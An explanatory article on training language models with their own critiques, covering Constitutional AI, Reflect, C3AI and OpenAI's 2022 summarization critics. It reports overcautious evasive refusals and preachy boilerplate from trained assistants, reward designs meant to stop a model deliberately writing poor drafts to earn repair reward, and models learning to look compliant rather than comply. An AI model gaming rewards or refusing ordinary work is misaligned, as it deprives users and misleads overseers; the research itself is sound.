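# Model-Written Self-Critiques as a Training Signal, and the Prompts That Make Them Work

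## What a self-generated critique is and how it can train a model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each token according to probabilities learned from a large body of writing. It can answer a question and then, given the question and its answer, write a critique explaining what is wrong with the answer. Since 2022, AI developers have used these critiques to train the models that write them.

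A critique is a written comment that points out flaws in an output. The model that writes it is the critic, and if the critic also wrote the output, or is a copy of the model that did, the comment is a self-critique. A revision is a new version of the output. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an early OpenAI paper on the subject, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) distinguished revisions that respond to a critique from direct revisions, which follow only a request to improve the text. Direct revisions are the usual baseline, because if they are just as good as revisions that respond to a critique, the critique added nothing.

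In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect inputs paired with good outputs and train the model to give those outputs a higher probability, token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Nobody has a formula for the quality of an essay or a summary, so developers often train another model, the reward model, to predict the score a judge would give. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people do the judging, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does.

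*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes RLAIF as replacing the human preferences in RLHF with an AI judge's. RLHF learns from $P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, the probability that a person prefers output $y_1$ to output $y_2$ for the prompt $x$. RLAIF uses $P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ instead. The labels become much cheaper, but any bias in the AI judge passes into any model trained on them.

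### Four routes from a critique to training

A made-up news item reads, "The council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Road bridge from March to June for repairs. People on foot or on bicycles can still cross." A model asked to summarize this writes that the council will close the bridge from March to July for repairs. The summary contains one factual error, the end date, and one omission, the people who can still cross. When asked for a critique, the model replies that the end date should be June and that the summary should mention pedestrians and cyclists. A developer can use those two remarks in four ways.

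The most direct way to use the critiques is to have the model rewrite the summary in light of them, then fine-tune it on the rewrite. Each training example pairs the original request and news item with the corrected summary, usually without the critique. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) did this in its first stage, using written principles to guide the critiques. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of training with feedback in words, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note that early studies kept only the revision, while some later ones left the critique in the input so the model could learn how a criticism leads to a correction. They warn that a model trained with the critique in its input may learn to follow criticism even when it is wrong. Training without the critique can still pass on the critic's mistakes. If the critic had caught the wrong month but missed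 the omission of the cyclists, the corrected summary would still leave them out, and the model would learn to make similar omissions.

A developer can instead reduce the critique to a score or a preference. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes the two common forms: a critique of one response that ends in a score, such as "3 out of 5", and a critique of two responses that ends by naming the better one. Suppose the model writes a second summary of the council item, with the right month but still no mention of the cyclists. The critic comments on both summaries and prefers the second. That preference becomes one of many thousands of labels used to train a reward model, which then scores new summaries during reinforcement learning. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) also introduced a shorter version, in which an off-the-shelf model assigns the rewards directly during reinforcement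 learning, without a separately trained reward model. In either version, the summarizer is trained on a numerical reward and not on the words of the critique. The reward is higher for one summary than for another, but it doesn't identify the month as the reason.

The developer can instead show the critique to a human rater, who then gives the label. A rater who skims the news item may well miss "July", but with the critique alongside, the rater only has to look up one date. Saunders and colleagues make the same point about software, where verifying a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. The rater still decides the label and can reject an invented flaw, meaning a problem that the critique describes but the output does not have. This safeguard depends on the rater's ability to recognize invented flaws, and Saunders and colleagues concede that a misleading critique of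 a good output may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one.

The remaining route trains the model to write the critique itself. In supervised form, the faulty summary stays in the input and the training target is the pair of remarks about June and the cyclists. Two recent methods apply this to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, leave the agent's mistaken step in the context, add a message that the step was wrong, and train the agent to explain the mistake and then give the right step. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, use a simpler method. Their agent attempts a task, writes an account of how the attempt went, and trains only on the words of that account, with the steps of the attempt as context.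 The hope in both methods is that once a model learns to explain its mistakes, it will make fewer of them, even when nobody asks it for a critique.

Reinforcement learning can also train a critic, but this requires a way to score critiques. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes three candidate rewards. The first is a grade for the critique alone, based on qualities such as specificity, faithfulness and importance. For the second, a judge compares the revision with the original without considering the critique, and gives 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if they are about equal and 0 if it is worse. For the third, the judge sees the request, both versions and the critique, and assesses whether the critique identified a real weakness and whether the revision fixed it. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) also bases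 the reward on revisions, using the share of those written from a critique that a judge prefers to the original, so a critique scores 0.7 if seven out of ten revisions are preferred.

If critiques are rewarded for improving the revision, nobody needs to grade the critiques themselves, but a bad critique can be rewarded. For example, a critique might falsely claim that the council summary misspells "Mill Road". If the model happens to check the dates while rewriting the summary and corrects July to June, the revision is better and the false critique receives full reward.

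### Measuring a critique: precision and recall

Precision and recall describe how far a critique can be trusted. Precision is the share of the flaws it names that are real, and recall is the share of the real flaws that it names. If an answer has 4 real flaws, and a critique names 5 flaws of which 3 are real, its precision is 3/5, or 60%, and its recall is 3/4, or 75%. Some papers combine the two in an F1 score, $2pr/(p+r)$, where $p$ is precision and $r$ is recall. In this example, the F1 score is about 67%.

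Asking a critic for a longer list usually moves the two numbers in opposite directions. Suppose it names its surest finding first and works down from there, on the same answer with 4 real flaws:

| Flaws named | Real flaws among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 100% |

Recall cannot fall as a critic lists more flaws, because the number of real flaws in the answer is fixed and the number found can't decrease. Precision falls whenever the new items are wrong more often than the earlier ones, as we would expect if the critic was less sure of them. If an answer has four real flaws, anything the critic lists after finding all four is invented. When there are no flaws to find, a critic that must always name something will have a precision of zero, because everything it names is invented.

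The harm from a mistaken critique depends on how the critique is used. When it guides a revision, the model may "correct" a passage that was right because the critique invented a flaw, and any flaw the critique missed goes into the training data uncorrected. When the critique is turned into a score, an invented flaw lowers the reward for a sound answer. When it helps a human rater, an invented flaw mostly wastes the rater's time. A model that learns to write critiques by imitation learns to invent flaws from the invented flaws in its training text.

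Measuring a critique's precision requires judging each point it makes. Measuring recall is harder because it requires a list of everything wrong with the answer, which seldom exists. In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) have GPT-4 write a reference answer and a reference critique. They split critiques into the smallest statements that can stand alone. Precision is the share of the critique's statements that are factually correct, and recall is the share of the reference critique's statements that the critique covers. The method is workable, but it measures recall against what GPT-4 noticed, so a flaw that both GPT-4 and the critic miss does not lower the score.

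Neither number, in its plain form, reflects how much a flaw matters. Saunders and colleagues had raters grade each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. If those grades have weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, an answer with two minor flaws, one medium flaw and one critical flaw has a total weight of 12. A critique that lists everything except the critical flaw has a recall of 75%, but by weight it has found only 4 out of 12, or a third.

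### Whether a model can find its own mistakes

Saunders and colleagues argue that a model may be able to point out its own mistakes because recognizing an error is often easier than avoiding one. This is their answer to an objection they raise themselves, that a model that understood the flaw could perhaps have avoided it in the first place. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but almost none to check. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to chains of reasoning. Producing a solution requires discovering a whole sequence of deductions that fit together, while checking one only requires judging whether the given steps are valid.

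In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022) argues that checking work is easier than doing it in many areas besides puzzles. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps a thousand hours, and four reviews of it take about twelve, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. He also lists exceptions, such as signatures, since signing your name is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature. He leaves open whether checking code is easier than writing it if the checker isn't allowed to run it.

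That last case is close to the position of a critic that can only read. Computer science gives less support than it seems to for the idea that checking is easier than solving. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems with quickly checkable solutions can't be solved quickly. But NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are quick to check, and deciding whether a summary has left out what matters is not obviously one of them.

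The argument against self-critique is that the critic has the same gaps as the author. Tayal and colleagues call this circularity. When an error comes from something the model does not know, internal feedback cannot supply the missing information. The council summary is an easy case because the critic can consult the news item and compare "July" with "June". The critic has no such source if the model is asked from memory when the bridge opened. If the model believes 1931 and the truth is 1913, a copy of it asked to check the answer also believes 1931. The critic can also share the author's judgment. A model that left the cyclists out because it gave them little weight may give them little weight again as critic. Researchers have measured models' failures to find their own errors.

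I find it most natural to read these as claims about different errors.

On a second look, a model can catch a slip, such as copying the wrong month from a text in plain view, but not a false belief. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) makes a related distinction between recalling a fact ("What is the capital of France?") and recognizing it ("Is Paris the capital of France?"). It describes three regimes: with too little exposure to a fact in training, a model can do neither; with more, it can recognize the fact but not recall it; with enough, it can do both. Self-critique from memory can help only in the middle regime.

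A model that checks its own work more accurately than it produces it would support the optimistic view. *Hard2Verify* (2025) offers a way to test this in mathematics. Human annotators mark every step of a model's solution as right or wrong, the model judges the same steps, and the share it got right is compared with the share it judged correctly. This comparison can mislead if the model gives every step the same verdict. If only 30% of the steps are right, a checker that rejects them all still agrees with the annotators 70% of the time. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting $\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$ from the checker's accuracy, where $\alpha$ is the share of candidates that are wrong, so that giving the same verdict every time scores at best zero. Critique-guided revisions that beat direct revisions for the same amount of computation would also support the optimistic view.

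Researchers can test for shared gaps by changing the critic or what it knows. If a different model of similar strength finds errors that the author's own critiques miss, the cause is something the author and critic have in common. If recall jumps once the critic receives a reference answer, the critic lacked knowledge rather than the ability to criticize. Zeng and colleagues use a similar setup, in which one model serves as both agent and critic, and the critic can see the correct actions and the grading criteria. A gain there would show that the model can explain a mistake when given the answer, but not that it can find the mistake unaided.

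## Constitutional AI: critique and revision guided by written principles

In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic set out to train an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why, without asking people to label any response as harmful. Their previous assistant, trained with RLHF, tended to answer sensitive questions with a stock phrase such as "I can't answer that", because crowdworkers had rated evasive responses highly. In the new method, the only human guidance about harm was a list of short written principles, called the constitution, and a few worked examples. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

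The method has two stages. The model first critiques and rewrites its own responses, and the researchers fine-tune on the rewrites. A model then compares pairs of responses against the principles, and its preferences supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

### From a harmful answer to a training example

The loop starts with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it complies with most requests, including harmful ones. The largest version had 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The prompts came from red teaming, in which people try to get a model to produce harmful output.

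In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app with the made-up name VeryEasyHack. The researchers then add a critique request to the conversation. It begins "Identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful" and then lists other faults, such as racist, dangerous or illegal content. The model answers that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The researchers then add a revision request for the model to rewrite the response without any such content. In the new version, the model advises strongly against the hack, calls it an invasion of the neighbor's privacy and warns of legal trouble.

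The researchers attached this revision to the user's original question and dropped everything in between. The result had the same form as the original exchange, so they could critique and revise it again. They ran each prompt through four passes, drawing a principle at random for each. A principle in this stage was a pair of instructions, one requesting a critique and the other a matching revision, and the researchers wrote 16 pairs. Many addressed harm in general terms, while others covered specific problems, such as misogyny, help with crime, or content unsuitable for young children.

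Bai and colleagues used 182,831 red-team prompts. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model generated the other 140,335 after seeing examples. With four critique-revision pairs per prompt, this comes to about 731,000 revisions. To keep the model useful, the researchers also included the helpful-only assistant's responses to 135,296 ordinary prompts, two for each prompt. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model with no assistant training on these responses and the revisions from all four passes. The training examples contain no critiques, so the critiques could influence the model only through the revisions.

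On inspection, the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later ones made smaller, subtler improvements. A preference model trained on human harmlessness labels gave higher scores with each revision, while one trained on helpfulness labels gave lower scores. The researchers advise caution about these numbers because preference models become less reliable at high scores. Crowdworkers found the fine-tuned model less harmful than the helpful-only assistant, but more harmful than an assistant trained by RLHF on both kinds of human label, and less helpful than either. The critique stage mainly served to give reinforcement learning a better starting point.

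### What the critiques contributed

The paper prints one full sequence of four critiques, which shows how the method can go wrong. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the assistant offers tips, such as going when the store is busy and picking small items. The first critique correctly objects that this is practical advice on committing a crime, but it also makes the strained claim that suggesting the user take candy and gum could harm lower-income communities. In the first revision, the assistant refuses, says that stealing is against the law and points the user to food banks.

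The second critique calls the response perfect, and the second revision hardly changes it. The third wrongly says that the assistant should also have pointed out that theft is illegal, which the response already did in its first sentence, and the model adds a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth critique says that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though nothing suggests that the user is a child. The fourth revision then removes the point about the law that the third critique had called for. Drawing principles at random makes such reversals likely, because the model writes each critique under a different principle and never weighs one against another.

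Some of the critique requests push the model toward finding fault. Four of the 16 ask for the "strongest argument" that the response was harmful or could improve, and several others are worded as if there is harm to identify. The rest are more neutral and ask whether the response was, for example, insensitive or inappropriate for children.

By contrast, some of the worked examples show the model that a critique may find no flaws. The researchers added the examples because the model sometimes wrote a revision where it should have written a critique, or the reverse. This technique, called few-shot prompting, places several completed examples, in this case five, in the prompt before the real task. In two of them, the assistant had already answered well, in one by refusing to endorse setting fire to a boss's car and in the other by objecting to a generalization about poor people. Each time, the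 sample critique approves the response and the sample revision repeats it word for word. The researchers did not measure whether this reduced invented flaws. In another example, about truthfulness, the assistant has explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The critique goes through the explanation claim by claim, separating what the model is sure of from what it doubts and from one theorem that is "probably just wrong".

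The examples have flaws. One critique states that arson "should be condoned", presumably a slip for "condemned". Another, about sexual consent, faults the assistant for omitting a warning about minors that the question did not call for. A model that imitates these examples may learn to write critiques that call for similar additions.

The experiment by Bai and colleagues only partly supports one of their listed contributions, the finding that generating critiques makes responses more harmless than revising directly. They had models of different sizes revise responses with and without a critique, then scored all the revisions with one preference model trained on harmlessness labels. Critiques helped the small models. For the large ones, the researchers report no noticeable difference in the text, but a slight benefit from critiques in the graph's caption. When they read the 52-billion-parameter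 model's critiques, they found some reasonable, but many inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses.

A bad critique can still lead to a good revision, most likely because the revision request already contains most of the useful information. In the wifi example, the request repeats the entire list of faults to remove, and a capable model can see without further help that hacking advice counts as one of them. A smaller model may need to write down the problem first. If this explanation is right, the critique should matter more when the flaw is harder to see than those that red-team prompts tend to produce.

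The experiment compared revisions, not models trained on them. Every model in the rest of the paper learned from revisions that followed critiques, so these results don't show how a model trained on direct revisions would have turned out. The harmlessness score is also coarse and might not reflect the benefit of a critique that caught a subtle problem.

The researchers kept the critiques because written critiques may make the model's reasoning more transparent and may help models uncover subtler harms. The paper doesn't test the second reason, and the first depends on the critiques being accurate. A reader of the third critique of the grocery-store answer would wrongly conclude that the model added a warning because the previous version had failed to mention the law.

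### Learning from comparisons

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each red-team prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, the two responses labeled (A) and (B), and a principle for choosing between them, such as which response "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". This stage also uses 16 principles, again drawn at random, but they are worded to elicit a choice rather than a list of faults.

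The feedback model need not write anything. The researchers read off the log probabilities $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ that it assigns to the two answers and turn them into a preference,

$p_A = e^{\ell_A} / (e^{\ell_A} + e^{\ell_B})$.

A $p_A$ of 0.7 enters the training data as 0.7, not rounded to 1. These soft labels worked much better than labels of 0 and 1, probably because the model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. A single preference model was trained on the 182,831 comparisons together with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and its scores then served as the reward.

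In one variant, the prompt "Let's think step-by-step" leads the feedback model to reason in words about the two responses before choosing one, which makes its output more like a critique that ends in a preference. On 438 test comparisons written by the researchers, this made larger models considerably more accurate at picking the better response, and averaging over five reasoning samples raised accuracy a little further.

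When the model reasons before choosing between two answers, it assigns its choice a probability near 1, even if the choice was close. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so that 99% became 60% and 2% became 40%. Without the clamp, the trained assistant drifted toward more extreme responses. A range of 20% to 80% had improved results slightly, and the narrower range improved them further.

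The way preference models are trained suggests why such a tight limit helps. A preference model usually converts the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two responses into a probability with the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. To match a label $p$, it must separate the scores by $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is about 4.6 for a label of 0.99, 1.4 for 0.8 and 0.4 for 0.6. Clamping a label of 0.99 to 0.6 therefore keeps the same response preferred but shrinks its reward advantage by a factor of about eleven, which weakens the incentive to push a winning trait to excess. The drawback is that blatant and marginal differences in harm receive the same label.

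Crowdworkers then compared the assistants, making 10,274 pairwise choices about helpfulness and 8,135 about harmlessness. They judged those trained on AI feedback more harmless than those trained on human feedback. Step-by-step reasoning made the assistant slightly more harmless still, but slightly less helpful. A change in the instructions favored the new method. The crowdworkers were told to prefer an explanation over an evasion if both were equally harmless, but the labels used to train the human-feedback assistant were collected before raters had this instruction. The researchers acknowledge this and believe it lowered that assistant's scores. The comparison shows that a model's preferences can replace human harm labels, but it gives no separate evidence for the written critiques of the first stage.

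Smaller models may not be able to sustain the process. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the workflow with the open model Llama 3-8B. The second stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Attacks succeeded 40.8% less often, but helpfulness fell by 9.8%. The final model also showed clear signs of model collapse, which is degradation that can occur when a model trains on its own output. Zhang suggests that a small model's output may be too poor to learn from. In the earlier ablation, critiques improved small models' revisions the most, but those revisions may still not be good enough to serve as training data.

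### Choosing and wording the principles

Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles used in the critique stage and found no significant effect on the harmlessness scores of the revisions. They expected a larger set to make the revisions more varied, which would help exploration during reinforcement learning, but they did not measure variety.

Wording seemed to matter more. With too much reinforcement learning, the assistant became harsh with users who made harmful requests, or added comforting boilerplate to nearly every answer, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some of the comparison principles, one to steer the feedback model away from responses that were "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive", and two others to discourage an accusatory or condescending tone. The assistant's behavior seemed to improve, though the researchers report this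 as an impression, not a measurement.

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied wording more systematically. They collected candidate rules from Anthropic's constitution, a public consultation and psychological research, and turned 185 of them into instructions of the form "Choose the response that ...". Llama-3-8B applied each instruction to 1,800 conversations in which people had picked one of two responses. The model's choice matched the human one 57.8% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. For conversations about helpfulness, the plainest instruction, which only told the model to choose the better answer, produced the most agreement, at 68.5%.

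Positively worded instructions ("most reliable") matched people's judgments more often than negatively worded ones ("least unreliable"). The odds of agreement were 27% higher, which would raise an agreement rate of 55% to about 61%. The odds were also about 5% higher for instructions about what a response does than for instructions about what it is like.

The pattern reversed after training. Kyrychenko and colleagues fine-tuned a model on preferences chosen with 58 of Anthropic's principles, then had Llama-3-8B judge, one principle at a time, whether the fine-tuned model's responses were better than a baseline model's. Eight of the ten principles with the highest win rates were negative, including one against aggression (62.7%). Eight of the ten with the lowest were positive, including one about putting humanity first (24.7%). The pattern was only approximate, since the lowest win rate, 23.3%,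 was for a negative principle about ethical sensitivity. The researchers suspect that a model can follow a specific prohibition more easily than an abstract ideal.

Across all 58 principles, the judge preferred the tuned model only 45.5% of the time on average, so by the standard of its own constitution the model did slightly worse than the baseline. But it did better on safety benchmarks. Its score for resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, rose from 0.447 to 0.580. Either the training taught something other than the principles, or an 8-billion-parameter judge is too weak to tell whether a response follows them. The near-chance agreement with people in the first experiment makes the second explanation plausible.

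The team also looked for redundancy among the principles. They linked principles that tended to favor the same responses, grouped them into clusters, and kept those that were distinct and stayed reliably in one cluster, which cut the list from 58 to 15. The model trained on the shorter list did better against jailbreaks (0.679) and refused fewer harmless requests, but did marginally worse on a test of misuse. This agrees with the 2022 finding that a longer constitution does not automatically improve results.

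These results don't test critique prompts directly, because C3AI's training has the model choose between responses and never asks for a critique or a revision. But the result about prohibitions may also apply to critique prompts, since 15 of the 16 critique requests from 2022 ask the model to look for something that should not be there. A critic can point to an insult more easily than to the place where a response fails to benefit humanity. Earlier work by Kundu and colleagues, which the C3AI team cites, found that a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to produce a relatively harmless assistant, while specific principles gave finer control.

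### Critique and revision while the model answers

Constitutional AI settles the principles before training, so a hospital or school that wants different ones would have to retrain the model. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) moves critique and revision to the moment when the model answers a user. The model is first given the whole constitution and asked for a draft, which it then rates from 1 to 5 on each principle. The draft goes on to critique and revision only if at least one rating is 1 or 2. Otherwise the user receives the draft.

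The critique request is more restrained than earlier ones. It asks for strengths as well as weaknesses, names the principles with low ratings, and tells the model to improve the response "without over-correcting or losing the response's core value". The model writes its reasoning, critique and revision in that order and in one go, so that the critique can influence the revision rather than justify it afterward.

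To make the task difficult, the researchers chose principles that the models had probably never learned to follow. One constitution had 12 principles, including gentle humor, postcolonial critique and attention to the next seven generations. The other had 10, including a rule to mention major events in U.S. history. GPT-4.1 rated the responses, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation. The shares of violations before and after the procedure were as follows.

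| Model | 12-principle constitution | 10-principle constitution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7.7% → 3.5% | 10.4% → 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% → 13.3% | 16.9% → 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% → 2.9% | 13.8% → 7.7% |

Violations fell for every model. Human raters agreed with GPT-4.1 about what counted as a violation in 81% to 89% of cases, about as often as they agreed with each other. But the baseline was the unrevised draft. Revising the draft with the same principles but no critique might have achieved much of the same improvement, so the question the 2022 ablation raised remains open.

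One of the printed conversations shows how literally a model can apply a constitution. A parent has been discussing how an allowance might motivate a child to do chores. Mistral gives its own draft a score of 1 on the principle about U.S. history, and its critique proposes the Great Depression and the Underground Railroad as lessons in teamwork. The revised answer tells the parent to use both when talking to the child about responsibility. The critique is accurate, because the draft left out U.S. history, but it doesn't help the parent. Whether a critique identifies problems that matter can depend entirely on who wrote the principles.

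The rating step spares good drafts from needless revision, and some evidence suggests this is worthwhile. Bell and colleagues compared Reflect with an adaptation of Self-Refine, an earlier technique in which a model repeatedly criticizes and rewrites its work. The adaptation writes a full critique of every response before deciding whether to revise. On the 12 difficult principles, one round of it reduced GPT-4.1-mini's violations to 1.8%, compared with 3.5% for Reflect, but used about twice as many tokens. On a constitution that asked only for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the model already followed, the drafts violated a principle 0.27% of the time. Reflect lowered this to 0.20%, while one round of the adaptation raised it to 0.60%. Such small rates rest on few responses, but one would expect an increase when a critic looks for flaws where there are almost none. Reflect's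 ratings also tend toward false alarms, flagging violations that the GPT-4.1 judge does not find.

The procedure also produces training data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 revised responses, and its average rating when tested without the principles rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5, close to the full procedure's 4.65. DPO on 1,364 pairs of drafts and revisions raised the rating only from 1.68 to 1.70. But when the researchers used fine-tuned models inside Reflect, the final responses could be worse than those of an ordinary model. They suspect that the fine-tuned models had learned what a compliant response looks like, including mentioning principles by name, and therefore rated their own poor drafts too highly. They also think that their GPT-4.1 judge favors responses that list the principles. If both suspicions are right, the 4.60 partly measures how compliant the responses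 look, not how well they follow the principles.

### Training a model to critique against unfamiliar principles

Because that method only prompts the model, it is limited by how well the model can already judge its drafts. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) trains that ability. The model writes a draft, checks it against the principles and, if it decides to revise, writes a critique and a revision, all in a single output. In one sample, a user wants help promoting separatist activities, and the model flatly refuses in its draft. In the critique, it approves of the refusal but notes that the draft offers no peaceful alternative, and in the revision it suggests community forums and educational campaigns.

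Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on examples of the whole process. The model being trained writes the drafts, and the larger GPT-4.1 writes the evaluations, critiques and revisions. Each example uses 8 to 15 principles sampled from a pool of 125, so that the model can't memorize a fixed constitution. The researchers discarded some of the examples in which the draft was left unchanged, until two thirds of the rest contained a revision.

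Reinforcement learning follows, with a method that samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares their rewards. Each output earns

$R = w_1 r_{\text{format}} + w_2 r_{\text{draft}} + w_3 r_{\text{revision}} + w_4 r_{\text{both}} + w_5 r_{\text{rank}} + w_6 r_{\text{length}}$,

where the $w$ terms are adjustable weights. A judge model compares the new draft with a response from the original, untrained model, and $r_{\text{draft}}$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The same judge compares the revision with the draft to set $r_{\text{revision}}$, with a cap on the penalty for a loss. Keeping the draft scores 0. An output that wins both comparisons collects an additional $r_{\text{both}}$ of 2. The remaining terms reward correct formatting and a high rank within the group, and penalize outputs longer than 512 tokens.

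The comparison with the original model prevents the model from earning reward by writing bad drafts on purpose and then repairing them, which it could do if only the improvement counted. The formula still has the usual weakness of rewards based on revisions, since no term assesses the critique itself. Bell and colleagues also concede that their results cannot rule out final responses that are unfaithful to the reasoning before them.

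The reward also encourages revision, since a successful revision can earn 1 and then the bonus, while leaving the draft alone earns nothing. The trained models revised 96.7% of their drafts, compared with 57.2% for the same models when only prompted to use Reflect. Qwen's rate rose from 21% to 100%. Many of the test prompts were designed to cause trouble, which may partly justify a high rate, but a model that revises every draft no longer distinguishes drafts that need fixing from those that don't.

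The paper's main measure is how well a model follows unfamiliar principles, as assessed by a judge. Across five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the trained version beat the original model with the principles in its instructions in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. It beat the original model prompted to use Reflect in 66.8% to 86.9%. The researchers then looked only at cases in which both versions revised, to separate better critiques from more frequent revision. In these cases, the trained version's win rate fell to 55.0% for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and 58.6% for the 32-billion one, neither clearly different from an even split, but stayed high for Mistral (76.9%) and Tulu (82.9%). So for some models much of the gain came from revising more often, while for others the revisions got better.

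Two further results are reasons for caution. Qwen beat its prompted version in 82.2% of comparisons, but its rate of outright violations was no lower. Its final responses were also more than two and a half times as long, and a fuller answer may win a comparison without being more compliant, although restricting response length made little difference to most win rates. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was also less reliable in close comparisons. It agreed with the majority of human raters in about 90% to 100% of comparisons with the plainly instructed model, but in only 61% of those with prompted Reflect on the unfamiliar principles and 47% on a set of financial principles. The human raters also preferred the trained model in these close comparisons, but by smaller margins and on small samples.

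In one variant, the researchers replaced the strong judge in reinforcement learning with the original Tulu model, so Tulu supplied its own training signal in that phase. The resulting model beat prompted Reflect 79.7% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the model trained with the strong judge and 64.4% for one that had only the supervised phase. Training on Tulu's own verdicts therefore improved the model beyond what it had learned from GPT-4.1's examples. However, Tulu only had to compare two responses, not say what was wrong with either.

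Bell and colleagues also trained an Olmo model with their own version of the 2022 procedure. Their new method beat this 2022-style model in 77.1% of comparisons on unfamiliar principles, even with those principles in the 2022-style model's instructions, and in 59.0% on financial ones. The test favors a model trained to adapt to new principles. It doesn't measure how thoroughly Constitutional AI instills a single set of principles, which is what the method was meant to do.

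### Anthropic's current constitution

Anthropic still trains Claude with a constitution. The previous version was a list of separate principles, but the one it published in January 2026 is a long document that explains how the company wants Claude to behave and why. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including material that helps the model understand the constitution, conversations to which it might apply, responses in keeping with it, and rankings of possible responses.

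The rankings resemble the comparison stage of 2022. A model could produce responses that follow the constitution through critique and revision, but it could equally write them in one attempt with the constitution in its context. Anthropic does not say in the announcement which method it uses, or whether Claude's training still includes written self-critiques.

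## OpenAI's summarization critics of 2022

The Anthropic team judged critiques only by the revisions that followed them. Earlier in 2022, Saunders and colleagues had examined the critiques themselves, testing whether a model's criticisms of its own summaries help human raters catch errors and whether the model states all the flaws it can detect. They used GPT-3-style models trained only by supervised fine-tuning, so their percentages describe early critic models.

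### One model with several jobs

The main task was topic-based summarization, in which the model summarizes one aspect of a text. Contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles. They then demonstrated the other tasks in the table below, mostly on outputs from the team's latest model. The examples are about a story set in the video game Minecraft, featuring a king named Steve.

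| Task | What the model receives | Example of its output |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Passage and question | The story is set in a medieval kingdom. |
| Judge an answer | Passage, question and answer | Yes, the answer has a flaw. |
| Write a critique | Passage, question and answer | The answer should mention that the setting is a video game. |
| Judge a critique | All of these and the critique | Yes, the critique is valid and helpful. |
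| Revise after a critique | All of these and the critique | The story is set in a medieval kingdom in Minecraft. |
| Revise directly | Passage, question and answer | An improved answer |

The researchers trained a single model on all of these tasks at once. A separate critic might have missed a flaw simply because it had learned less than the model that wrote the summary. By using the same weights for both tasks, the researchers expected the model to have the same information about mistakes when critiquing as when writing. The result can therefore fairly be called self-critique, although the model might still use that information better in one task than in another.

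For the two judging tasks, the team turned the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" into a single score for "Yes", as Bai and colleagues later did with (A) and (B). This score is called helpfulness when the model judges a critique and critiqueability when it judges an answer, where it is the model's estimate of the chance that the answer has a flaw.

The format of the critique task pushed the model toward finding fault. The researchers prompted it to say whether there were any critiques of the answer and, if so, to write one. In the training data, every critique came after the word "Yes", so a model prompted for a critique had to name something even when the answer was perfect. In one randomly chosen sample, the task was to give three approaches to accompanying Bach's motets. The model's answer listed three, and the model estimated the chance of a flaw at only 0.178. But its critiques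 were that the answer did not define "a cappella", was not a complete sentence and used pronouns unclearly. A rater rejected all three critiques. The researchers addressed the problem by using the critiqueability score to decide whether to ask for a critique, and the helpfulness score to decide whether to keep it.

### Critiques as help for human raters

In the main experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked raters to list as many flaws as they could in a summary, reading only as much of the text as they needed. For each question, the model wrote one summary and a person wrote two, one honestly and one with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to spot. Raters reviewed each summary with or without help from the model, which made six conditions, each assigned to a different rater.

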